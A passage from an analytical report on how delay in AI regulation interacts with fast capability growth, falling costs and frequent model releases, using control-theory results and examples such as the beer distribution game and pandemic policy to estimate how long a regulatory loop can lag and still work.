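The error may be much larger for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At METR's rate of growth, horizons on real work would take about 22 months to grow 33-fold. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.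 The exact ratios are uncertain because METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons directly. But in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI also reports a shortfall. None of the six leading models it tested on some of its own staff's work met its standard for an employee.

### What a given ability costs

Some safeguards work only while few people can afford or obtain a capable model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

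The 13-fold figure is an average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. These figures track prices for answering test questions, which exclude the cost of having a person check the work. Companies may also be selling below cost to win customers.

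The cost of a new level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Access therefore spreads fastest just after a new ability appears, when officials have had the least time to study it.

Models that anyone can download widen access further. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A rule that requires developers to screen their customers therefore works for about a year before people can get similar performance on a home computer. The EU postponed its stand-alone high-risk duties by more than a year.

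### How often companies release models

For an agency that examines models one at a time, the number of releases determines the workload. Publications by METR and Epoch AI name at least seven OpenAI models released in the twelve months to November 2026: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about one every seven weeks from a single company, and the actual number of releases is higher because this list leaves out other versions.

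METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't manage to measure every notable model. It had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 when it listed the gaps in its coverage. If a public agency took three months to review an OpenAI model, the company would probably have released one or two newer models before the review ended.

The number of releases is a poor guide to how much AI has changed. Developers decide what counts as a new model, and they can give large and minor improvements the same kind of name. They might also respond to a review requirement by releasing fewer, larger updates, which would lower the count without slowing progress.

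### The argument that adoption sets the pace

Capability, cost and releases describe the technology, whereas most rules exist to deal with its effects. If those effects take years to arrive, a regulator doesn't need to keep up with the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society through people and organisations. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and organisations then have to learn to use those products, which can be very slow.

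Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. They also note that counts of users can exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

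In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and they ask whether reform could safely make drug testing faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

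If they are right, a delay of three years could be acceptable for many rules. But adoption is harder to measure than capability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but this is weak evidence of how much work people give it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity available to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or doubled about every five and a half months. Capacity limits how much people can use agents, but actual use could grow more slowly.

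Adoption in medicine is slow partly because the law requires evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale, which is one reason clinical trials take years. Slow adoption there doesn't show that fields without such rules can safely wait for them. Adoption can also be quick when it requires no reorganisation, as when a software company adds an AI feature to a program that an office already uses.

### Fast harms and slow ones

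Cyberattacks don't depend on wide adoption of AI, because one attacker with a capable model may be enough. Models have also improved fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into a system. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, found two critical flaws. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

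The most urgent part of this episode lasted days. Italy's emergency order against OpenAI, the fastest enforcement described above, came four months after the release of ChatGPT. No agency could have drafted a useful rule after learning of the PHP flaws. The law could have helped only through measures already in place, such as a confidential way to report flaws or a duty on important sites to install fixes promptly.

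So far, the harm has been smaller than the danger. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Earlier that month, Stewart had cited Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both findings support Kapoor and colleagues on resilience, since quick defensive work can prevent a new ability from causing widespread damage, but they don't support using the pace of adoption as the deadline. A flat trend in incidents is also weak evidence about the chance of one very large attack.

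AI companies are another exception, because they can use their own models as soon as they build them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Kapoor and colleagues are more sceptical about automated research. They asked experts to review papers written by leading AI agents, and the reviewers clearly rejected them. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that can't produce a good paper by itself may still save researchers a great deal of time. Regulators therefore can't count on slow adoption elsewhere in the economy to give them time to update rules on AI companies' internal use of AI.

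Most workplace change fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. An employer has to decide which tasks to hand over, check the results, train staff and perhaps renegotiate contracts. Reliability is also an obstacle, since Naam's figures imply that AI at OpenAI could reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 12 minutes. Programming is changing faster than most occupations, and OpenAI's spending on coding agents has risen sharply, but a rule for all employers also has to suit the occupations that change more slowly.

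A harm can be serious even when the technology causing it changes slowly. If hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant today, a rule that arrives in three years comes too late for that person. But the rule will probably still fit the systems employers use by then, because employers replace them gradually. By contrast, a test for dangerous capabilities that took as long to write could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

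### Matching rules to speeds

The table lists several kinds of rule, the measure that matters most for each, and an estimate of what would change during a two-year delay if recent trends continued.

| Kind of rule | What to track | Recent speed | Change during a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against dangerous abilities | Capability | Time horizon doubles about every 131 days | Models can do tasks about 48 times as long |
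| Limits on who can obtain an ability | Cost | Halves about every 99 days | The same score costs about 170 times less |
| Review of each new model | Releases | About one every seven weeks from OpenAI | At least 14 more OpenAI models |
| Rules for workplaces and hospitals | Adoption | Often years, with exceptions such as programming | More people use the systems, many of which are still familiar |
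| Response to an attack under way | Harm | Days | The attack is over long before the rule applies |

Some laws regulate several things that change at different speeds. The EU AI Act covers both hiring software, whose pace of change depends on employers, and the most capable general-purpose models, whose pace depends on AI laboratories. Under the original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply a year before those for hiring software. The gap has since grown to 28 months, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, were late.

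## When does delay make control fail?

A regulator that keeps responding to a hazard may eventually bring it back to an acceptable level, even though each response is out of date when it takes effect. Whether it succeeds depends on how much the hazard grows during the delay and how strongly the regulator responds. For simple processes, control engineers have worked out the exact conditions under which control succeeds.

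### A growing hazard and a late response

Let x(t) be how far the hazard is above the acceptable level at time t, and let x′(t) be the rate at which x is changing. Left alone, the deviation grows at rate p. The regulator pushes it down in proportion to its size, but what takes effect today is the response to the deviation at a time T ago. (From here on, T is the whole loop delay.) Together, these give

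x′(t) = p x(t) − k x(t − T)

where k is the gain. If k is 0.2 per month, a deviation of 10 units leads the regulator to remove 2 units a month, starting T months later.

Without any delay, the equation becomes x′ = (p − k)x, and the deviation shrinks whenever k is larger than p. With a delay, k must still exceed p. Suppose the deviation has been steady for at least the length of the delay. Growth adds p times the deviation and the response removes k times it, so if k is smaller than p, the deviation starts to rise. The response is then based on an earlier, smaller deviation, so it falls further short.

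A large k instead makes the process overshoot the target, because the regulator's responses to the old, large deviation keep arriving for a time T after the deviation has gone. The regulator then has to correct in the other direction, again too late, like the bather in the shower. If k is too large, each swing is bigger than the last.

To find the largest safe gain, look for the borderline case in which the swings neither grow nor shrink. A steady swing has the form x(t) = cos ωt, where ω measures how fast it goes back and forth. Put this into the equation and expand cos(ωt − ωT) as cos ωt cos ωT + sin ωt sin ωT. The two sides match at every moment only if

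k cos ωT = p and k sin ωT = ω.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan ωT = ω/p, which rearranges to

pT = ωT / tan ωT.

For any angle between zero and a quarter turn, the tangent is larger than the angle (in radians), so the right-hand side is always less than 1. The borderline therefore exists only if pT is less than 1. (Swings fast enough to take the angle beyond a full turn have borderlines too, but they only add further ways to fail.)

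When pT is 0.5, any gain between p and about 2.5p works. When pT is 0.9, the gain must be between p and 1.17p, which leaves little room for misjudgment. When pT is 1, no gain works. With a longer delay, a weak response lets the deviation grow steadily, and a strong one makes it grow in swings. Mirkin derives the same limit for this kind of response in *Time Delays in Control Systems* (2024).

The deviation grows 2.7-fold during a delay of 1/p, which is about 1.44 doubling times. The same limit applies if the response takes effect gradually. With a time constant of T, this simple kind of response still works only if pT is less than 1, but the gain is easier to choose because any value above p is then enough.

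### Responding to the trend as well

Officials can also respond to how fast the deviation is rising. In the equation, this replaces x(t − T) with x(t − T) + D x′(t − T), where D is the weight they give to the trend. For small D, this sum is roughly the deviation at time t − T + D, so responding to the trend shortens the effective delay by about D.

D can't be very large, because responding to the rate of change also alters that rate. A sudden jump in the rate comes back after each delay with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by kD. If kD is 1 or more, these jumps never die away. Since kD must be less than 1 and k must exceed p, D must be less than 1/p. Responding to the trend can therefore add at most 1/p to the tolerable delay, which raises the limit from 1/p to 2/p.

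Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that a much wider class of controllers, called *linear time-invariant*, can do no better. A linear controller responds twice as strongly to a deviation twice as large, and a time-invariant controller responds the same way to the same history whenever it occurs. If a single controller must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum, their general formula, which *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) restates, puts that maximum at 2/p for simple exponential growth. Designers can get as close to that maximum as they like.

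Getting close to the limit is rarely worthwhile. Middleton and Miller warn that controllers near it may perform badly when the model of the process is slightly wrong, and they do not propose such controllers for practical use. Mirkin adds that these controllers tend to become extremely slow to respond.

The limit is lower still if the process at first reacts in the wrong direction. Middleton and Miller's limit then becomes 2/p − 2/z, where 1/z is roughly how long the wrong-way reaction lasts. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives an example in which this reaction is so brief that it lowers the limit by only about 1%. The effect could be larger in regulation, for example if developers rushed to release models before a rule applied. If the hazard doubled every 4.3 months, a wrong-way reaction lasting about three months would cut the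 limit from 12.4 months to 6.4.

Regulators can sometimes avoid the 2/p limit. It applies to a controller that must also work with zero delay, a condition regulators don't have to meet because no legislature acts instantly. A regulator who knows that the delay is exactly two years can design a response for that delay. In theory, a linear controller that changes its settings over time can tolerate any delay, even an unknown one, but Mirkin considers the known method impractical.

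### What a known delay costs

Delay makes control worse even when the regulator knows exactly how long the delay is. Suppose a surprise pushes the hazard up. No response can take effect until time T has passed, and by then the deviation has grown by a factor of e^(pT). Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives the general result that any linear controller that keeps such a process stable must amplify some disturbances by at least e^(pT).

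*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) gives a short proof that the same floor applies to measurement errors. To hold back a deviation growing at rate p, the controller has to match its present size. But the latest information is a time T old, and the deviation was smaller then by a factor of e^(pT), so the controller must scale up what it sees by that factor. It can't separate the true deviation from measurement errors, so it scales up the errors too. A theorem about complex functions then guarantees that at least one steady pattern of errors is amplified this much.

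Åström's rule of thumb is to keep pT below 0.33. At 0.33, the smallest possible amplification is about 1.4. The textbook chapter *Frequency Domain Design* uses a different method and gets a similar limit of 0.3. Under either limit, the delay should be less than about half a doubling time.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip illustrates the rule. The stick falls away from upright at a growth rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the stick's length. Short sticks fall faster, which is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. To keep pT below 0.33, the stick must be at least about 100T² metres long, with T in seconds. Åström takes the delay in the human nervous system to be 0.07 seconds, so a person needs a stick at least half a metre long. A machine with a camera that takes 50 pictures a second has a delay of 0.02 seconds and could balance a four-centimetre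 stick.

The rule describes comfortable control, and people can go somewhat beyond it. Leong and Doyle put the human delay at 0.3 seconds, because this task relies on vision and conscious thought. With that delay, the rule would require a stick more than eight metres long, but people can balance much shorter ones. For a stick with an effective length of one metre, pT is about 0.95, so some errors grow at least 2.6-fold. Leong and Doyle point out that the stick's swings are unavoidable and widen as the task becomes harder.

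Where the person looks also matters. Leong and Doyle report that watching a point low on the stick, with the top out of view, makes balancing harder than shortening the stick does. A regulator that follows a poor indicator of hazard may have a similar problem, and reducing the delay would only partly solve it.

More skilful design doesn't remove these limits. Stein (2003) describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without automatic control, a small error in the angle of its nose could double in about 0.12 seconds. The aircraft's structure and computers limited how quickly the control system could respond. Stein calculated that any controller that met the performance target would amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. Stein explains that designers can shift the amplification from some disturbances to others but cannot eliminate it. Several expert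 teams worked on the problem, and none could meet the military's usual safety margin, so the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

### The limits for AI

To estimate these limits, we use METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability, as a proxy for hazard, which has no comparable measure. The time horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and about every seven months over a longer period. The table shows the longest loop delay that each condition allows and the amplification that a two-year delay would cause.

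| | Condition | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Åström's rule of thumb | pT below 0.33 | 2 months | 3.3 months |
| Response to the size of the deviation only | pT below 1 | 6.2 months | 10.1 months |
| Best linear time-invariant controller for every delay from zero | pT below 2 | 12.4 months | 20.2 months |
| Smallest possible amplification with a 24-month delay | e^(pT) | 48-fold | 11-fold |

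With 48-fold amplification, a measurement error equal to 2% of the acceptable level could push the hazard away from that level by almost 100%. This is the worst case, since the loop amplifies other errors less. But no linear controller could make the worst case smaller, and a real regulator would do worse.

Most of the laws described earlier, including those of California and the EU, took longer than any of these limits allows. China's rules for generative AI took four months from first draft to legal effect, which is within the limit for a simple response but longer than the rule of thumb allows. The delay from ChatGPT's release to legal effect was too long for a simple response if the hazard doubles every 4.3 months, but short enough if it doubles every seven.

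The comparison is rough because each of these delays covers a single law, while the equation describes a regulator that responds continuously. It may be more useful to start from a given delay and calculate how fast a hazard can grow and still be controlled. A simple response with a two-year delay can control a hazard only if the hazard takes at least about 17 months to double. Åström's rule of thumb would require a doubling time of at least about four years.

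The biggest uncertainty is how hazard relates to capability. If hazard grows with the square root of the time horizon, its growth rate is half as large and all the limits are twice as long, while if it grows with the square, the limits are half as long. Some hazards may hardly grow until models reach a particular ability and then jump, which a single growth rate can't describe.

### When deviations do not grow by themselves

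Many problems stay roughly the same size until someone deals with them. For these, p is zero and the equation becomes

x′(t) = −b x(t − T)

where b is the gain. The borderline conditions from before now give cos ωT = 0, so ωT is a quarter turn, or π/2, and b equals ω. The loop is therefore stable whenever bT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. However long the delay, a small enough b satisfies this condition.

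With a two-year delay, b must be below about 0.065, which means correcting less than about 6.5% of the deviation each month. Just below that limit, the process would still swing back and forth for a long time, and each full swing would last about eight years. Avoiding swings altogether requires a b of about 0.015 or less.

Middleton and Miller's theorem gives the same condition. A maximum tolerable delay exists only if the process grows, or keeps swinging, by itself. Otherwise, a suitable controller can tolerate any delay, although one that responds too strongly can still fail. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, making the response ten times stronger cuts the extra delay the loop can tolerate from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3. In another exercise, the process settles by itself and the response is so weak that no delay can make the loop unstable.

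A slow regulator should therefore respond gently to a problem that isn't growing. Biased hiring software may be an example, since a high rate of unfair rejections this year does not by itself cause a higher rate next year. A gentle response would be dangerous for a growing hazard, because a regulator whose gain is below p never catches up. So a slow regulator needs to know whether a problem causes its own growth before deciding how strongly to respond.

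Gentle correction can be too slow. With a two-year delay and a b of 0.015, the loop would be stable, but a new deviation would take almost five years to fall by half, and many applicants would lose jobs in the meantime.

### Acting on a forecast

The bather who turns the tap once and waits is acting on a forecast. In 1957 Otto Smith designed a controller that works this way, now known as the *Smith predictor*. It uses a model of the process and a record of its own recent actions to predict effects that have not yet arrived, and it responds to that prediction. If the model is perfect, the delay no longer affects stability, and the process responds to a new target as it would without a delay, only later.

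A regulator would do the same by writing rules for the AI systems it expects to exist when the rules take effect. To forecast a growing hazard, it has to multiply the present deviation by e^(pT) and subtract the effects of measures already on their way. Any error in its estimate of the present deviation grows by the same factor. With a 24-month delay and a doubling time of 4.3 months, that factor is again 48, so forecasting does not avoid Åström's bound.

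Smith's original design fails for a growing process. Mirkin explains that it can keep responses to instructions under control while an outside disturbance sets off growth that it never stops. Later designs, including one by Keiji Watanabe and Masami Itō, correct this fault but still depend on an accurate forecast.

Even with a perfect measurement of today's hazard, the forecast can get the growth rate wrong. A regulator that planned two years ahead using one end of METR's range of doubling times would misjudge the future hazard by a factor of five if the other end turned out to be correct.

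The controller can also be wrong about the delay. Mirkin analyses a Smith predictor for a process that does not grow. At moderate gains, the loop stays stable even if the delay is more than twice as long as the controller is designed for. But at a certain gain, a tiny increase more than halves the error the loop can tolerate, and an overrun of 67% is then enough to make it unstable. Above that gain, the loop can also become unstable if the delay is much shorter than expected, because the controller compensates for more delay than there is. Regulatory delays can overrun by 67% too. The EU's stand-alone high-risk duties were due 24 months after the AI Act entered into force, but they will now begin after 40.

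### Growth that feeds on itself

The equation's most important assumption is that the deviation grows in proportion to its own size. An exponential curve on a chart doesn't prove this. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, greater capability leads to faster growth, so slowing it now also makes later growth smaller. But if capability rises because investors keep spending more, the growth has an outside cause and would continue at the same pace whatever the regulator had achieved so far.

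With an outside push, the condition that pT must be less than 1 no longer applies, and a gentle response is stable but nearly useless when the delay is long. Suppose the push doubles every 4.3 months and the delay is 24 months. The regulator is then responding to a deviation 48 times smaller than the present one. Even the strongest stable response of the simple kind would reduce the deviation by less than 1% compared with no regulation. Control still fails, although the hazard doesn't swing back and forth.

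Exponential growth also has to end eventually. If it slows while the regulator is still responding, p falls and a delay that was too long may become tolerable. The calculations above therefore apply only while the trend lasts.

### Steering and stopping

The equation also assumes that the regulator steers, adjusting its response in proportion to the latest information. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to choose between steering and stopping. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) compared the two strategies using data from China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom.

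A *mitigation* strategy keeps the virus circulating but adjusts restrictions so that hospitals can cope. Test results were reported 9 to 12 days after a person became infectious, and the government needed another two to four days to decide and act. Before full lockdown, cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days. Casella used a stricter limit from Åström's *Limitations on Control System Performance* (2000) that leaves a safety margin for errors in the model. Under that limit, the total delay must be less than about a quarter of the doubling time. Mitigation would then be feasible only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others, but the number was around four at the start of these outbreaks. For a hazard that doubles every 4.3 months, the same limit would allow a delay of about one month.

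*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the strength of restrictions depends on delayed information about infections. In this model, control becomes unstable if the delay is too long relative to the average time that a person remains infectious.

*Suppression* means imposing one measure strong enough to make cases fall and leaving it in place. Casella found that this could work despite the delay, because the government does not need to keep adjusting its response to old figures. The linear limits do not cover such a policy, and Casella notes that no theorem extends them to every possible policy. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a measure that stops a hazard from growing, rather than one that tries to hold it at a chosen level.

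Efforts to stop an epidemic still have to begin early. Infections start to fall as soon as the measure works, but reported cases keep rising for the length of the delay, and the number of people who are ill peaks even later. Active cases peaked at about eight times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy and about ten times in France, so a government that waited until its hospitals were nearly full would have acted far too late.

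### How strong the response can be

In the equation, the regulator can always respond more strongly to a larger deviation, but real regulators run out of staff, legal powers and political support. If a regulator can remove at most U units of hazard a month, and growth adds p times the deviation each month, then a deviation larger than U/p keeps growing whatever the regulator does.

Delay lowers that threshold. The deviation grows by a factor of e^(pT) before the full response takes effect, so the regulator has to notice it before it reaches U/p divided by e^(pT). With a 24-month delay and a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is one forty-eighth of the largest deviation the regulator could reverse without the delay. At that size, the hazard may look too small to justify a strong response.

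Stein points out that no controller with limited strength can stabilize a growing process from every starting position. A limit on how fast the controller can change its response has the same effect. Stein's example is the Saab Gripen, a fighter aircraft that was unstable without automatic control and crashed while landing on a test flight in 1989. According to press reports that Stein cites, the control system became unstable because the aircraft's steering surfaces could not move as fast as the system required.

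For AI, the available strength depends on what the regulator is trying to control. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs only on the company's own servers. If the developer has already published the model for download, U may be close to zero, and a faster regulator would gain little unless it could act before publication.

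## Does late regulation overshoot and swing back?

Control theory predicts that a regulator will repeatedly swing past its target if it responds too strongly for the length of its delay. In experiments, people who manage simple systems with delays produce such swings. AI policy has changed direction several times since 2023, but a rule's late effects can't explain most of these reversals, often because the rule had barely begun to work.

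### How measures pile up

Suppose a hazard is 12 units above the acceptable level and would stay there without regulation. Each year the regulator adopts a rule strong enough to remove whatever excess it sees, and each rule takes effect two years later. In year 0 it sees 12 units and adopts a rule to remove them. In year 1 it still sees 12 units, because the first rule has not taken effect, so it adopts a second rule of the same size. The first rule brings the excess to zero in year 2. The second takes effect in year 3 and pushes the hazard 12 units below the acceptable level, where the rules prevent a good deal of harmless activity. The regulator starts to repeal rules, but repeal also takes two years, so it repeals too much and the hazard rises above the acceptable level again.

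| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess hazard if the regulator looks only at the current level | 12 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 0 | 12 |
| Excess hazard if it also counts rules on their way | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both regulators have the same delay and the same information about the hazard. The second works like a Smith predictor. In year 1 it subtracts the pending rule's expected effect from the excess, so it adopts no new rule.

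A more cautious regulator that ignores pending rules still overshoots, but by less. If it sets each rule to remove only half of the excess it sees, the process goes 3 units past the target in year 4, and the later swings die away. Being able to cancel a rule quickly also helps, because a regulator that noticed in year 2 that the excess had gone could withdraw the second rule before it took effect.

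### The beer distribution game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989, John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether people take into account what is already on its way. Teams of four played a board game about supplying beer, with one player each running the shop, the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory. Each week, every player filled incoming orders and decided how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Deliveries arrived about four weeks after an order. A case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer cost a dollar. The players could not discuss their plans.

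Customers bought four cases a week for four weeks, then eight a week for the rest of the game. That was the only outside change. Stocks fell while the larger orders were still in transit, so players ordered more, and more again when the beer still did not arrive. When it all arrived, they cut their orders to almost nothing and held large stocks for weeks. The swings were larger further up the chain because each player reacted to the exaggerated orders of the player below.

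Over 36 weeks, the 11 teams that Sterman analysed spent an average of about $2,000 each. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost about $200. Sterman fitted a similar rule to each player's decisions and found that players gave beer on order only about a third of the weight they gave beer in stock. Afterwards, many players blamed the customers and guessed that demand had risen and fallen, though it had risen once and stayed there.

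A rule that a legislature has adopted but does not yet apply is like beer that has been ordered but not delivered. Public debate tends to focus on harms that are visible now, which a pending rule does not yet reduce, so legislators may add more rules than they need. The European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act before any of the Act's original duties had applied. This was hardly excessive, though, because the original duties mostly did not cover such models.

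Lawmakers have a harder job than Sterman's players in that nobody knows how much harm a pending rule will prevent, whereas each case of beer on order will become one case in stock. But their job is easier in that they can postpone or repeal a rule before it takes effect, while players could not cancel an order.

### The economists' precedent

A. W. Phillips, an electrical engineer who became an economist, studied this problem in government spending. His *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954) used control theory to compare three kinds of policy. A *proportional* policy responds to the current shortfall in output, a *derivative* policy responds to how fast the shortfall is changing, and an *integral* policy keeps adding to its response for as long as the shortfall lasts. In Phillips's model, a proportional policy by itself left part of the shortfall uncorrected. An integral policy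 removed the whole shortfall but tended to cause cycles, which a derivative element could damp.

Permanent rules make regulation work like an integral policy. If a legislature adopts another rule each time it finds that the problem persists, the number of rules keeps growing until the problem is gone, and by then more are already being prepared. In a second paper in 1957, Phillips found that the results also depended on the length and shape of the lags. He warned that economists knew too little about these lags to recommend detailed policies.

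Milton Friedman reached a similar warning with much simpler mathematics. In a 1953 essay on full-employment policy, he treated national income as the sum of two parts: what it would have been without the policy, X, and the effect of the policy, Y. If σ stands for how much each part typically varies and r for the correlation between them, the variance of income is

σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2rσ_Xσ_Y.

The policy steadies income only if the resulting variance is less than σ_X², which requires r to be below −σ_Y/(2σ_X). A policy as strong as the fluctuations it is meant to offset therefore needs a correlation below −0.5. If its timing is no better than random, r is zero, and any policy makes income less steady.

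For regular cycles, this condition limits how late a policy can arrive and still help. A full-strength policy, which would cancel the fluctuations if it were on time, helps only if it arrives less than a sixth of a cycle late. A weaker policy can arrive later, up to a quarter of a cycle. With a two-year delay, a full-strength policy would therefore worsen any cycle shorter than 12 years, and even the weakest would worsen any cycle shorter than eight.

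Friedman later argued that monetary lags are long and variable. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he reported that growth in the money supply peaked about 16 months before business activity on average, but that the interval ranged from 6 to 29 months. He concluded that a central bank should stop trying to offset each fluctuation and let the money supply grow at a fixed rate. His argument applies only partly to AI, because AI capabilities have followed a rising trend rather than a cycle. It applies better to fluctuations around that trend, such as waves of fraud or public alarm after an incident.

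### A model in which the regulated parties react

Sterman's customers did not care what the players did, whereas companies watch the regulator. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population of agents who decide whether to follow the rules in light of how likely punishment is. Breaking the rules brings a net benefit a, and punishment costs C. Let x be the share of agents who break the rules, T the institution's delay and q the chance of punishment, which rises with the share of rule-breakers that the institution saw a time T ago. The share then changes according to a *delayed replicator equation*, in which behaviour that pays off spreads:

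x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C q(x(t − T))].

The chance of punishment follows an S-shaped curve, q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − c))), where x is the share of rule-breakers. It is one half when x equals the threshold c, and s sets how sharply it rises there. When s is large, the chance that the institution punishes a violation jumps from almost zero to almost one as x passes c.

The share of rule-breakers stops changing when the expected punishment equals the benefit, so that q = a/C. Call this share x*. Close to it, a small deviation u follows the equation

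u′(t) = −b u(t − T), with b = s a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C).

This is the equation for a problem that does not grow by itself, so the balance is stable as long as bT is less than π/2. The longest tolerable delay is therefore

T_c = π / (2 s a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)).

A sharper response lowers the critical delay because the sharpness s multiplies the gain b. If punishment rises steeply around the threshold, a small change in the old figures produces a large change in punishment today. In Itkin's numerical example, with a = 2, C = 7, c = 0.72 and s = 10, the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Doubling the sharpness would cut it to 0.25. Beyond the critical delay, the share of rule-breakers swings up and down. Itkin proves that these swings settle at a limited size, which grows from zero as the delay increases past the critical value.

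Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical, and the institution punished agents according to an alarm level that was several steps old. Agents with a *fixed policy* chose at random with set odds, whatever the institution did. *Reactive* agents had no memory of past punishment and became more radical as soon as the alarm was low. *Learning* agents kept a running estimate of how well each choice had turned out. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway".

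| Delay in steps | Fixed policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" here if the share of radical agents rose above 40% at any point in its second half. The share did not have to keep growing, and its average over the second half never went above 30%. The runaway rate depends heavily on the cutoff. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, it would be 100% with a cutoff of 30% and 64% with a cutoff of 50%. The order of the three groups stayed the same at every cutoff Itkin tried.

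The result for fixed-policy agents follows from the design, because they ignore the regulator and so can't take part in a feedback loop. Reactive agents treat every quiet period as an opportunity to escalate, so they all escalate together, and punishment reaches them after the alarm has risen again. Learning agents remember earlier punishment and hold back, but the sharpness of the regulator's response still affected them. At a delay of 15 steps, their runaway rate rose from 16% with the gentlest response to 64% with the sharpest.

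Itkin also let the regulator learn, but still gave it only the same outdated information. Runaway fell from 32% of runs to 20%, but the share of runs with smaller swings rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway could be due to chance.

Itkin did not fit the model to any real regulator and calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast". A step has no length in months, so a delay of eight steps can't be compared with the delay of any law. AI companies also differ from all three kinds of agent because they read draft legislation, plan for dates years ahead and lobby to change the rules. This could steady the loop or give the companies better ways to exploit it.

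Itkin recommends that institutions respond gradually and avoid sharp thresholds. The model does not support this advice for a hazard that grows by itself.

### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

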